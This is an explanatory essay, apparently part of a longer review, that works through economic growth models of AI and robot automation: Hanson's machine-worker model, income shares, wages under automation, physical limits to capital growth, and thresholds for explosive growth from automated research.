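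Once machine workers are profitable, firms keep building them until the wage falls to the required amount. From then on, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

### The growth equation

In growth rates, with g for output, the production function becomes:

g = general technology growth + α × growth of L + β × growth of K + γ × growth of M

With a constant interest rate, ordinary capital grows at g and the quantity of computers at g + q, as in Oulton's model. Before the switch, labour grows at the rate of population growth, n. Putting these in and collecting the terms in g gives:

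**g = (general technology growth + α × n + γ × q) / (1 − β − γ)**

If the exponents added up to one, the denominator would equal α, and this would be Oulton's formula with population growth added. Hanson assumes 1 per cent growth in general technology and 1.5 per cent in population:

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 0.043

World output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Computers contribute 0.7 points to the numerator and general technology contributes 1 point, so about 40 per cent of technological progress comes from computers.

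After the switch, firms can buy labour at the price of computers, so the quantity of labour also grows at g + q. In the equation, the 0.25 moves from α to γ:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45

Output now grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. Human population growth drops out of the equation, because people are a negligible part of the workforce.

The falling price of computers accounts for nearly all of the increase. If computer prices stayed flat, the equation would give growth of 2.9 per cent before the switch and 4.3 per cent after it. Being able to manufacture workers therefore adds only about one and a half points of growth in this model, and the other 41 points come from the falling cost of making them.

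The result also depends heavily on the share of 0.23 left for fixed inputs. Hanson raised the other three shares by 20 per cent, which cuts the share for fixed inputs to 0.076, and lowered the rate of general technological progress to keep the old growth rate unchanged. Output after the switch then doubled in less than six months. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5 per cent, so 0.23 looks like a cautious assumption.

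### Faster general progress

Hanson kept general technology growing at 1 per cent a year throughout. Only that rate differs between the rows of the table. The first row contains his results, and the other two are calculated from his equation. In the last row, general technology improves as fast as computers.

| General technology growth | Growth before machine workers | Output doubles in | Growth after | Output doubles in |
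|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 16 years | 45% | 18 months |
| 5% | 12.6% | 5.5 years | 62% | 13 months |
| 34.7% | 74% | 11 months | 191% | 4 months |

Before the switch, raising general progress from 1 to 5 per cent roughly triples growth. If all technology improved as fast as computers, growth would reach 74 per cent, even with people still doing all the work. That is well above the growth rate with machine workers and general progress at 1 per cent.

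General technology affects growth so strongly because it has a weight of one in the numerator, while the fall in computer prices has a weight of γ. Both are divided by the same denominator. Before the switch, γ is 0.02, so one point of general progress adds as much growth as 50 points of computer price decline. After the switch, γ is 0.27, so one point of general progress adds as much as about 3.7 points of price decline.

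Machine workers thus make computing progress matter far more for growth relative to general progress, but they also roughly double the effect of general progress. Each point of general progress adds 2.1 points of growth before the switch and 4.3 after, because the output that firms reinvest then buys machine workers as well as equipment.

Before the switch, computing alone could match 5 per cent general progress only if computer prices fell slightly more than tenfold every year. Such a rate is plausible for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. But AI is only part of firms' spending on computing, so the weight on this faster rate would be smaller than 0.02.

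### Moore's Law for Everything

Altman described the economy-wide version in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". The title refers to the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He explained the idea at a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), saying he expected the cost of intelligence to halve every two years, or every 18 months, and people to have twice as much of what they value every two years. Anton Korinek, who chaired the seminar, restated this as halving the cost of everything, or doubling the size of the economy, every two years.

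The cost of intelligence is a computing price, and the amount of things people can have is total output. Hanson's equation connects the two only if machines can do people's jobs. If computer prices halve every two years, output in his model doubles every 16 years before machine workers arrive and every 18 months afterwards. Altman's two-year doubling is slightly slower than Hanson's result with machine workers and about eight times faster than his result without them.

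According to the equation, without machine workers, general technology would have to grow by about 15.6 per cent a year for output to double every two years. If general technology doubled every two years, as a literal reading of the title suggests, output would double every 11 months, because capital accumulation magnifies the gain.

At the seminar, William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that every industry could keep up with computing. He expected health care and education to lag because they need so much human contact. He suggested that Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy. Averaged over all sectors, that is about 8.7 per cent a year at first. Using this as the general rate in Hanson's equation would give growth of about 20 per cent before machine workers arrive, although the Baumol effect would shrink the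 faster half's weight in that average over time.

### Human-only jobs, gradual automation and learning

Some jobs might stay human because customers want a person, and Hanson mentions the status of being served by one. If such jobs keep 5 per cent of income, only 0.20 of labour's 0.25 share of income moves to machines. Growth after the switch is 31 per cent a year instead of 45, and output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Wages in those jobs rise with output, because machines cannot replace the people who do them.

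In the basic model, all jobs also become automatable at the same time. In a second version, Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs below a cutoff in this ranking, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the cutoff rises and labour's share of income gradually passes to computing.

The growth equation keeps its old form when the fraction of automated jobs is fixed. With Hanson's numbers, it gives growth of about 8 per cent a year with a quarter of jobs automated, 16 per cent with half and 27 per cent with three-quarters. Growth speeds up long before automation is complete because jobs are fairly easy to substitute for one another under Cobb-Douglas. If the elasticity of substitution were well below one, the remaining human jobs would hold back growth.

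Automation can be fast in this version. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the line as in the job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by an average of 22 per cent a year, Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. He assumes that growth rate, so the example illustrates how fast the change could be rather than forecasting it.

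**Learning by doing.** In another variant, technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. General technology rises with the total output that the world has ever produced, and computer prices fall with the total number of computers ever used. Hanson writes these as power laws with exponents φ and ψ. In steady growth, general technology then grows at φ × g, and computer prices fall at ψ/(1−ψ) × g. The growth equation becomes:

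g = α × n / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1−ψ))

With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, the equation reproduces the 16-year doubling time. At these values, each doubling of experience raises general technology by 17 per cent and cuts computer prices by 46 per cent.

The denominator is now about 0.09, and it contains γ multiplied by nine. If labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and computing gains the difference, the denominator falls almost to zero and Hanson's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. With fixed rates of progress, the same shift shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. At a labour share of 0.24, the denominator is negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

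Such a sharp threshold is a reason for caution. Even rounding matters, since Hanson's rounded parameters give about 15 months at a share of 0.241 rather than 13. US income shares have moved by several percentage points since 2000 without a similar change in growth. The variant shows that feedback from output to technology can turn a small change in shares into a very large change in growth, but its parameters are not precise enough to locate the threshold. Hanson preferred the fixed-rate version because he wanted conservative estimates.

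### How much the assumptions matter

Hanson ignores depreciation and assumes that new capital can be used immediately, but neither assumption affects the long-run growth rate in his equation. If 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, or if machines take a year to build, investors need a higher return and hold less capital. Output is then lower at every date but eventually grows at the same rate.

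Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined depreciation and delays in a similar model. Theirs has no technological progress at all, and computer prices stay constant. Output still grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than:

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They put the cost at about $15,000, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power and the price of chips, so a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough. Spreading the effect of each investment over several years lowers their predicted growth only slightly.

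The same change would barely move growth in Hanson's model, where growth is 4.3 per cent if computer prices stay flat. The two models respond differently because they treat fixed inputs differently. Erdil and Besiroglu's exponents on labour and capital add up to one, so an economy can grow quickly just by copying its workers and machines, whereas Hanson's add up to 0.77, so copying runs into diminishing returns and only falling prices keep growth high. Predicted growth therefore depends more on how much land, energy and other slow-growing inputs matter than on how long it takes to build a data centre.

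Still, physical computing capacity would have to be built very fast. After the switch, the quantity of computing grows by g + q, or about 80 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten months. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips in use has doubled at about that pace for six years. But those chips started from a small base, and spending on information processing equipment was still under 2 per cent of US GDP in 2024.

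The interest rate in Hanson's model is constant during steady growth, but it cannot be the same before and after the switch. At 6 per cent, investors would want ordinary capital worth more than eight years of output. Expanding that stock by 45 per cent a year would cost almost four times the economy's annual output.

Interest rates would have to rise sharply in the economy of machine workers. In his June 1998 essay, Hanson used a standard rule in which the rate of return equals people's discount rate, about 3 per cent, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. That gives 5 per cent when consumption grows by 2 per cent, and about 47 per cent with machine workers. In his later article for IEEE Spectrum, he likewise predicted interest rates about as high as the growth rate. At a 47 per cent return, investors in the model put about three-quarters of output into new capital, compared with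 about 40 per cent before. If people saved less, output would be lower, but its long-run growth rate would not change.

The Cobb-Douglas form matters more, because it keeps machine labour's share of income at 0.25 however abundant that labour becomes. With an elasticity of substitution below one, as Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks, growth would fall from 45 per cent over time. Hanson had described such weak links in his June essay, where he noted that generating electricity at almost no cost would have only a minor effect in the short term, since most of the price of electricity pays for transporting it.

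Machine workers may also get cheaper more slowly than computers, because many jobs need a robot body, and motors and metal do not halve in price every two years. Hanson's most detailed version separates hardware from software and lets only hardware prices fall quickly. He concludes that his results still hold, but their size depends on the split between the two. If half of the 0.25 went to parts with stable prices, his equation would give growth of 26 per cent instead of 45 per cent after the switch.

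### The 2025 projection

The growth equation contains no date for the switch, so Hanson looked to history for one. He reported a median prediction that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, and noted that cheap computers would match the raw power of the human brain at about that time.

The switch did not happen on schedule. Bivens reports in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that US GDP grew by 2.2 per cent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. If GDP had been doubling every two years, it would have grown by about 41 per cent over that year.

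The method behind the date was weak from the start. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. He then assumed that the industrial era would last for about as many doublings of output as an earlier era had. In a revision from 2000, one version of the model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 as possible dates for the end of the industrial era. The version he preferred gave 1976, 1996 and 2072, and the first two had already passed.

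He also tested the preferred version using only data up to 1900. This moved its date for the full arrival of the industrial era from 2020, the estimate with all the data, to about 2060, but hardly changed its estimate of the era's doubling time. He concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth-rate estimates. By 2008 he was writing that the next transition was either overdue or due by about 2075.

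A missed date is evidence against this reading of history, but much weaker evidence against the equation, which only describes growth before and after machine workers become cheap enough. Income shares are a more direct sign of the switch, since computing's share should rise from 2 per cent towards 27 per cent while labour's collapses. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) bet against both changes happening soon. He offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5 per cent of the US economy by 2025, and 12-to-1 odds that labour's share of income would not fall below 40 per cent. The hardware share had fallen from 2.3 per cent in 1997 to 1.56 per cent in 2012, and labour's share was 58 per cent. On 1 January 2025 he added a note saying that he had won the labour-share bet but could not find the man who owed him $100.

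## Capital and labour shares when machines replace workers

Hanson's results depend heavily on how much of production uses inputs that firms can manufacture, such as buildings and equipment. Labour becomes such an input when machines can do people's jobs. Trammell and Korinek's review centres on whether machines will substitute for workers closely enough that capital accumulation can drive growth on its own. If they do, the labour share falls towards zero, and a given rate of technological progress produces far more growth than it does today.

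### Growth from accumulation alone

In the simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, not TFP, and B is the yearly output of one worker. An extra unit of machinery adds A to yearly output however much machinery there already is, so capital has no diminishing returns. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of machinery wears out each year, capital eventually grows at the rate s × A − δ, even without technological progress.

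Suppose output is 100, of which workers produce 60 and machines 40. Each year, machines yield 30 per cent of their cost, people save 40 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out. Output grows by 10 per cent a year at first and by about 7 per cent later. Workers earn 60 throughout, so the labour share falls as output grows. It is 11 per cent after 20 years, when output is about 540, and under 3 per cent after 40 years, when output is about 2,300.

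If machines also improve, A rises and growth keeps speeding up. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. But the acceleration can be much slower. If A rises by 3 per cent a year, s × A takes about 23 years to double.

### Inputs that nobody can manufacture

Trammell and Korinek also give a more cautious version with a third input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals:

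Y = TFP × F(K, L)^r × W^(1−r)

W is the fixed input, which they call land for short, and F combines machines and labour. The exponent r is the share of income that goes to machines and labour together. After full automation, labour is a negligible part of that bundle, so r becomes the share of reproducible inputs, meaning those that the economy can make more of. In the long run, machines grow as fast as output and land does not grow, so:

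g = TFP growth + r × g

**g = TFP growth / (1 − share of reproducible inputs)**

With a constant population, this is the usual rule of dividing TFP growth by the labour share, but with land's share in place of labour's. In today's economy, the reproducible share is the ordinary capital share.

| Share of reproducible inputs | Growth with TFP growth of 1.2% | Growth with TFP growth of 2.4% | Growth with TFP growth of 3.6% |
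|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 80% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 90% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| 95% | 24% | 48% | 72% |

Trammell and Korinek consider a rise in the capital share from 33 to 95 per cent. They choose 95 per cent because natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today. If TFP growth stayed at 1.2 per cent a year, this would raise economic growth from 1.8 to 24 per cent a year.

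Faster TFP growth and a higher capital share each increase the other's effect on growth. Starting from the top left of the table, doubling TFP growth in all sectors adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, and raising the capital share to 95 per cent adds 22. Doing both adds 46. If AI can also replace workers, a forecast that includes faster technological progress everywhere but keeps the labour share at 0.6 therefore leaves out most of the possible effect.

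The formula is very sensitive at high capital shares. If fixed inputs earn 10 per cent of income instead of 5, growth halves to 12 per cent. With Hanson's figure of 23 per cent, growth is only 5.2 per cent.

Growth can also take a very long time to reach these rates. Suppose that when full automation arrives, capital is worth three years of output, people save 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With a reproducible share of 95 per cent and TFP growth of 1.2 per cent, growth starts at 2.8 per cent. It reaches 7 per cent after 50 years and 12 per cent after a century. The rise is slow because savings limit how fast capital can grow, and output per unit of capital rises by only about 1 per cent a year.

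Growth is high from the start only if new machines produce a lot relative to their cost. The 24 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to growth in the first decades after automation without some idea of how quickly machines pay for themselves.

### Fast growth with a stable labour share

Fast growth and a falling labour share usually go together in these models, but Trammell and Korinek describe an exception. In it, machines can build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still need both machines and people under a Cobb-Douglas function. If the number of machines grows by 20 per cent a year and capital's exponent in consumer goods is 0.4, consumption grows by 8 per cent a year. Workers keep 60 per cent of the income from consumer goods, however many machines there are.

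This case requires an elasticity of exactly one. If it is lower, labour holds back consumption, and if it is higher, the labour share falls. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case aside, although they see some resemblance to recent decades, when manufacturing became more capital-intensive while demand for workers in consumer services stayed high.

A stable share can also come from two opposing forces. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022), Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections) and Xiaojie Liu distinguish machines that get better at their current tasks from machines that take over human tasks. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, these two kinds of progress push the shares in opposite directions. Growth can then be balanced even though all technological progress takes place in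 machines.

A task model in Trammell and Korinek's review helps to show why. Machines do a share b of all tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with a term Z added for the quality of machines, output is:

Y = 1 / [b² / (Z × K) + (1 − b)² / L]

If capital and labour earn what they add to output, their shares are:

capital share = b² × Y / (Z × K)

labour share = (1 − b)² × Y / L

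Automation raises b, which raises the capital share. Better machines raise Z, which lowers the capital share because abundant machine work loses value relative to scarce human work. If Z grows twice as fast as b, the two effects cancel and the capital share stays constant. Output per worker then grows at twice the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. For example, if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year.

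AI's effect on growth and income shares depends on the balance between how fast machines improve and how fast they take over tasks. If machines improve faster in every industry but take over no extra tasks, the capital share falls and the additional growth fades. If automation also speeds up, to 2 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, growth can double to 4 per cent with no change in income shares. This balance ends if machines take over all the remaining tasks, because labour is then no longer essential.

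### When wages rise and when they fall

Workers with a tiny share of a huge output can still earn more than they do today. Under perfect substitution, the wage equals B, so it rises only when workers themselves become more productive. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes, and all technological progress takes place in machines, the wage formula in Trammell and Korinek's review implies:

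wage growth = output growth / elasticity of substitution

If output grows by 20 per cent a year, wages grow by 10 per cent a year at an elasticity of 2 and by 2 per cent at an elasticity of 10. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has caught up. If their skills differ, the existing population's total wages rise, although people in the jobs that immigrants do best may lose.

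A fixed input such as land weakens this result. As machines multiply, each worker and machine has less land to use, and more income goes to landowners. If land receives 5 per cent of income, wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20, which would make them almost perfect substitutes.

Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment people use. Suppose robots can produce goods alone, while people need equipment to produce the same goods, and that equipment earns 40 per cent of the income from this production. When robots improve, investors stop buying equipment for people until its return matches that of robots. Doubling robot productivity then cuts wages by 37 per cent. To prevent a fall, the technology that helps workers has to improve at least two-thirds as fast as robots.

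Acemoglu's *Capital and Wages* describes an economy in which more capital leads firms to automate more. Wages grow in the long run, but a higher saving rate first reduces them and later slows their growth.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are extremely complex, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever.

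If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse. In a later version, Korinek and Suh add that wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

The task formula above shows this pattern. The wages below assume that one machine can do the work of one person in any task that can be automated, and that the wage without automation is 1.

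| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 40 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises wages because people can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. With 4 machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 55 per cent of tasks and is back to its starting level of 1 at 80 per cent. With 40 machines per worker, the wage rises to almost 14 before it falls. Rising wages during most of the transition would therefore be weak evidence of what wages will be at the end.

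Korinek and Suh's own calibration also shows wages rising, then falling to a low level. Trammell and Korinek accept the initial rise but doubt that past data can reveal the final wage. The data show how well people and machines work together, but not how much a person would produce compared with a machine that can do everything. In their equations, with an elasticity of 0.5, two sets of parameters can fit the past equally well yet give final wages that differ by a factor of four.

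### Work after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo treats computing power as the key reproducible input. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, plus energy and machinery for physical work. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and logistics are examples of bottleneck work, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

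As computing becomes abundant, it pays to automate all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output becomes:

Y = value of a unit of computing × (total computing + computing needed to replicate all workers)

Output then grows as fast as total computing, and people earn the cost of the computing that could replace them. If a system that does a nurse's job costs $30,000 a year to run, a nurse earns $30,000 a year. Supplementary work may stay with people forever, but it can't pay more than the cost of the computing that could do it, because employers would then automate it.

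The labour share cannot exceed the human share of all computing power, which goes to zero as computers multiply, though this may take a while. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the low end, eight billion people have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If the world's computing capacity doubled every ten months, computers would take about 11 years to match that low estimate.

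Restrepo also argues that total wages must be at least as high as in an economy without any AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This argument holds only if no inputs besides computing and human skill are scarce. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to make these inputs more plentiful as well.

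In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers will gain. His comparison starts from no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In the table above, further automation lowers wages in an economy that starts at the peak, unless the economy also adds machines. They also point out that wages have tended to fall when automation removed the most expert part of a job.

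How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate tasks one by one as they acquire enough of it, and wages adjust smoothly. When firms have plenty of computing but lack a capable algorithm, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once. Before that happens, workers earn a large premium for doing the last tasks that limit output and still need people.

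Some jobs may stay human because customers prefer a person. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as possible examples, and compare them to horses and sailboats, which people still spend money on even though engines have replaced them for most purposes. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict how much such work will pay.

### Saving, land and energy

Capital accumulation depends on saving, and full automation could raise or lower the saving rate. Higher returns encourage people to save more, but people who expect to be much richer may prefer to spend now. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a falling labour share could raise total saving. They also show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from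 accelerating when machines keep improving.

Land and energy would eventually limit growth, but output could grow a lot first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the ratio above 5,000. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could still grow 67-fold before using all habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year. These limits would rule out a century of very fast growth, but not a short burst.

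### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis revised in May 2026, uses data on US industries to estimate how fast capital could accumulate if AI and robots did all work but no other technology improved. It combines government input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity and other goods each industry uses, with data on equipment, buildings and depreciation. From these it calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the highest growth rate an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output.

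In an economy with a single product, the calculation is simple:

growth = (1 − materials used − replacement of worn-out capital) / capital needed

All three quantities are per dollar of yearly output. If producing a dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of worn-out capital, 50 cents is left. If it also requires 80 cents of equipment and buildings, the growth rate is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent a year. The analysis solves the same problem for 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the rows above it.

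| Assumption | Doubling time at current plant use | Doubling time with round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at a realistic cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in installing equipment and buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

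Even in the slowest case, a doubling every three years, growth is 26 per cent a year. With round-the-clock staffing, it is 38 per cent.

Replacing workers costs little in this calculation. A robot body is assumed to cost $30,000 and, working almost without a break, to do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and automated workers needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before applying the table's remaining assumptions. The main limit on growth is the time it takes to build ordinary factories and machinery.

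Energy and construction limit growth more. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Before accounting for delays and consumption, switching all energy to solar power with batteries, at the costs projected for 2030, would cut the continuous growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to 0.50. A two-year wait before new buildings come into use would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

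Other rich countries have similar industrial structures. Assuming free labour and using less detailed data, the average rate for 16 of them is 0.54, and the lowest is 0.39, in Germany. The average excludes Britain, whose capital data look unreliable, and Ireland, where multinationals' profit-shifting inflates measured output relative to the capital located there.

These are upper limits for current production methods, not forecasts of the first years after automation. Machinery would have to grow from 1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 5 to 20 per cent, which would take several years. The calculation also leaves out fixed inputs such as building sites. No large economy has grown nearly this fast. Erdil and Besiroglu put China's catch-up growth at about 10 per cent a year over long periods and 15 per cent in its best years.

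With these estimates, the fixed-factor model would no longer start slowly. If machines produced 64 per cent of their value each year and people saved half of output, growth would start at about 27 per cent and fall gradually towards 24 per cent, rather than taking a century to reach such rates.

### Diminishing returns to machines

The most serious objection to these models is that they assume away diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that capital accumulation can sustain growth forever only if the exponent on capital is exactly one. If it is even slightly lower, each new machine adds less than the one before, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves. On this view, the prediction of explosive growth rests on a special mathematical assumption instead of evidence. The essay adds that income differences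 between countries come mostly from technology and institutions, not the amount of capital.

Without technological progress, growth would eventually stop, but this could take an extremely long time if the exponent is close to one. With an exponent of 0.95, the number of machines must rise about a million-fold before output per machine halves. With 0.9, it must rise a thousand-fold, and with Hanson's 0.77, only 20-fold. Any steady TFP growth then keeps the economy growing at the rate in the fixed-factor formula. Past differences between countries provide limited evidence here, because no country could ever manufacture workers.

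The objection is much stronger if fixed inputs are hard to replace. Their share of income is below 5 per cent today, but it would rise as machines multiplied if the elasticity of substitution between machines and natural resources were below one. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting share of 5 per cent, output could rise at most 20-fold without more resources or better ways of using them. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about Restrepo's model, in which doubling computing and labour always doubles output even if materials, space and energy stay the same.

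Trammell and Korinek report that studies often find an elasticity well below one for energy in the short run but a considerably higher one over longer periods. They suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. A 20-fold increase in output would still be enormous, equal to about 11 years of growth at 30 per cent a year. After that, growth would depend on how quickly technology allowed more to be produced from the same energy, materials and land.

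Another question in the essay is who would buy all the output if wages were a negligible part of income. Consumption can keep pace with output. If people save half of a growing output, they consume the other half, which grows just as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times over, even without new products. Whether people would receive that income depends on who owns the machines.

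## Automated research and progress outside computing

A growing stock of machines does not by itself produce better medicines or stronger steel. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the 24 per cent growth rate requires TFP to keep rising by 1.2 per cent a year, and that takes research. If AI can do research, progress in computing can spread to fields that have little to do with computers. How much it spreads depends on how hard new ideas are to find and how much of the research AI can take over.

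### From research effort to technology

An idea production function is a formula for how fast technology improves, given the amount of research and the current level of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses this one:

growth of TFP = c × S^λ × TFP^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 68 per cent. One possible reason is that some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time TFP doubles, the same number of researchers produces only about a fifth as much growth.

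Growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to offset this. That requires λ × growth of S to equal β × growth of TFP, which gives:

**long-run TFP growth = (λ / β) × growth of research effort**

Research effort grew by an estimated 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015, which the paper rounds to 4. The formula then gives TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year. Dividing this by a labour share of 0.6 gives 2.1 per cent annual growth in output per person, close to the historical US rate.

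Over those 85 years, research effort rose about 36-fold without speeding up growth. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, 2020) documented this decline in research productivity across the whole economy and in particular technologies such as computer chips.

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on something outside it, usually population growth. A one-time jump in research effort raises the level of output in the long run but not its growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) shows that a higher saving rate has the same effect in a recent version of the theory.

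Suppose AI raises research effort fivefold once, and effort then resumes growing by 4 per cent a year. TFP growth jumps from 1.25 to 4.2 per cent a year, then falls to 2.6 per cent after ten years and 1.5 per cent after 50. TFP ends up 65 per cent higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 1.25 per cent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which effective research effort grows fivefold every year, after AI systems have matched the total effort of human researchers. In this scenario, total factor productivity rises about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Diminishing returns are still severe, since the 50-fold gain takes roughly ten million times as much research.

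### Four kinds of work that feed one another

AI research effort can only keep multiplying if something keeps producing more and better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the feedback behind this. AI can take over tasks in four kinds of work:

- software research, which makes AI algorithms more efficient
- hardware research, which makes chips better for their price
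- general research, which raises TFP in the rest of the economy
- final output, meaning the production of goods and services

AI labour is the amount of work that AI systems can do. It grows when software or hardware improves, and also when the economy buys more chips. Spending on chips grows with output, so:

growth of AI labour = software progress + hardware progress + output growth

Diminishing returns differ greatly between research on chips, software and general technology. One measure is how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. For chips, the figure is about five, because the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold (about four doublings) between the 1970s and the 2010s, while chip density doubled roughly 20 times. Davidson and colleagues put the figure for software at about one, using a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress by Anson Ho and co-authors.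 For general technology, it is only about 0.32, close to the ratio of λ to β above.

The model uses a Cobb-Douglas function to combine the tasks that AI does with those that people do. If AI does 10 per cent of the tasks in a field, 1 per cent more AI labour raises that field's total effort by 0.1 per cent. Leaving out population growth, and writing h for the growth of AI labour, this gives:

software progress = 1 × (share of software tasks automated) × h

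hardware progress = 5 × (share of hardware tasks automated) × h

general progress = 0.32 × (share of general research automated) × h

output growth = general progress / 0.6 + (share of final output tasks automated) × h

The division by 0.6, the labour share, again reflects the extra capital that TFP growth pays for. It raises the weight on general research from 0.32 to 0.53. Adding software progress, hardware progress and output growth gives the growth of AI labour that h itself causes. If that is more than h, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one, and growth keeps accelerating. The condition for explosive growth is therefore:

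**software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + final output > 1**

Each term stands for the share of tasks that AI does in that kind of work. The table gives the share at which the sum reaches 1.

| Work that AI takes over | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| General research only | Out of reach (the sum is at most 0.53) |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Final output only | 100% |
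| General research and final output | 65% |
| Everything except hardware research | 40% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All four | 13% |

For example, if AI does 10 per cent of tasks in all four, the sum is 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.75, so growth is faster than before but settles at a constant rate. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in the other three, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 1.33, so growth is explosive.

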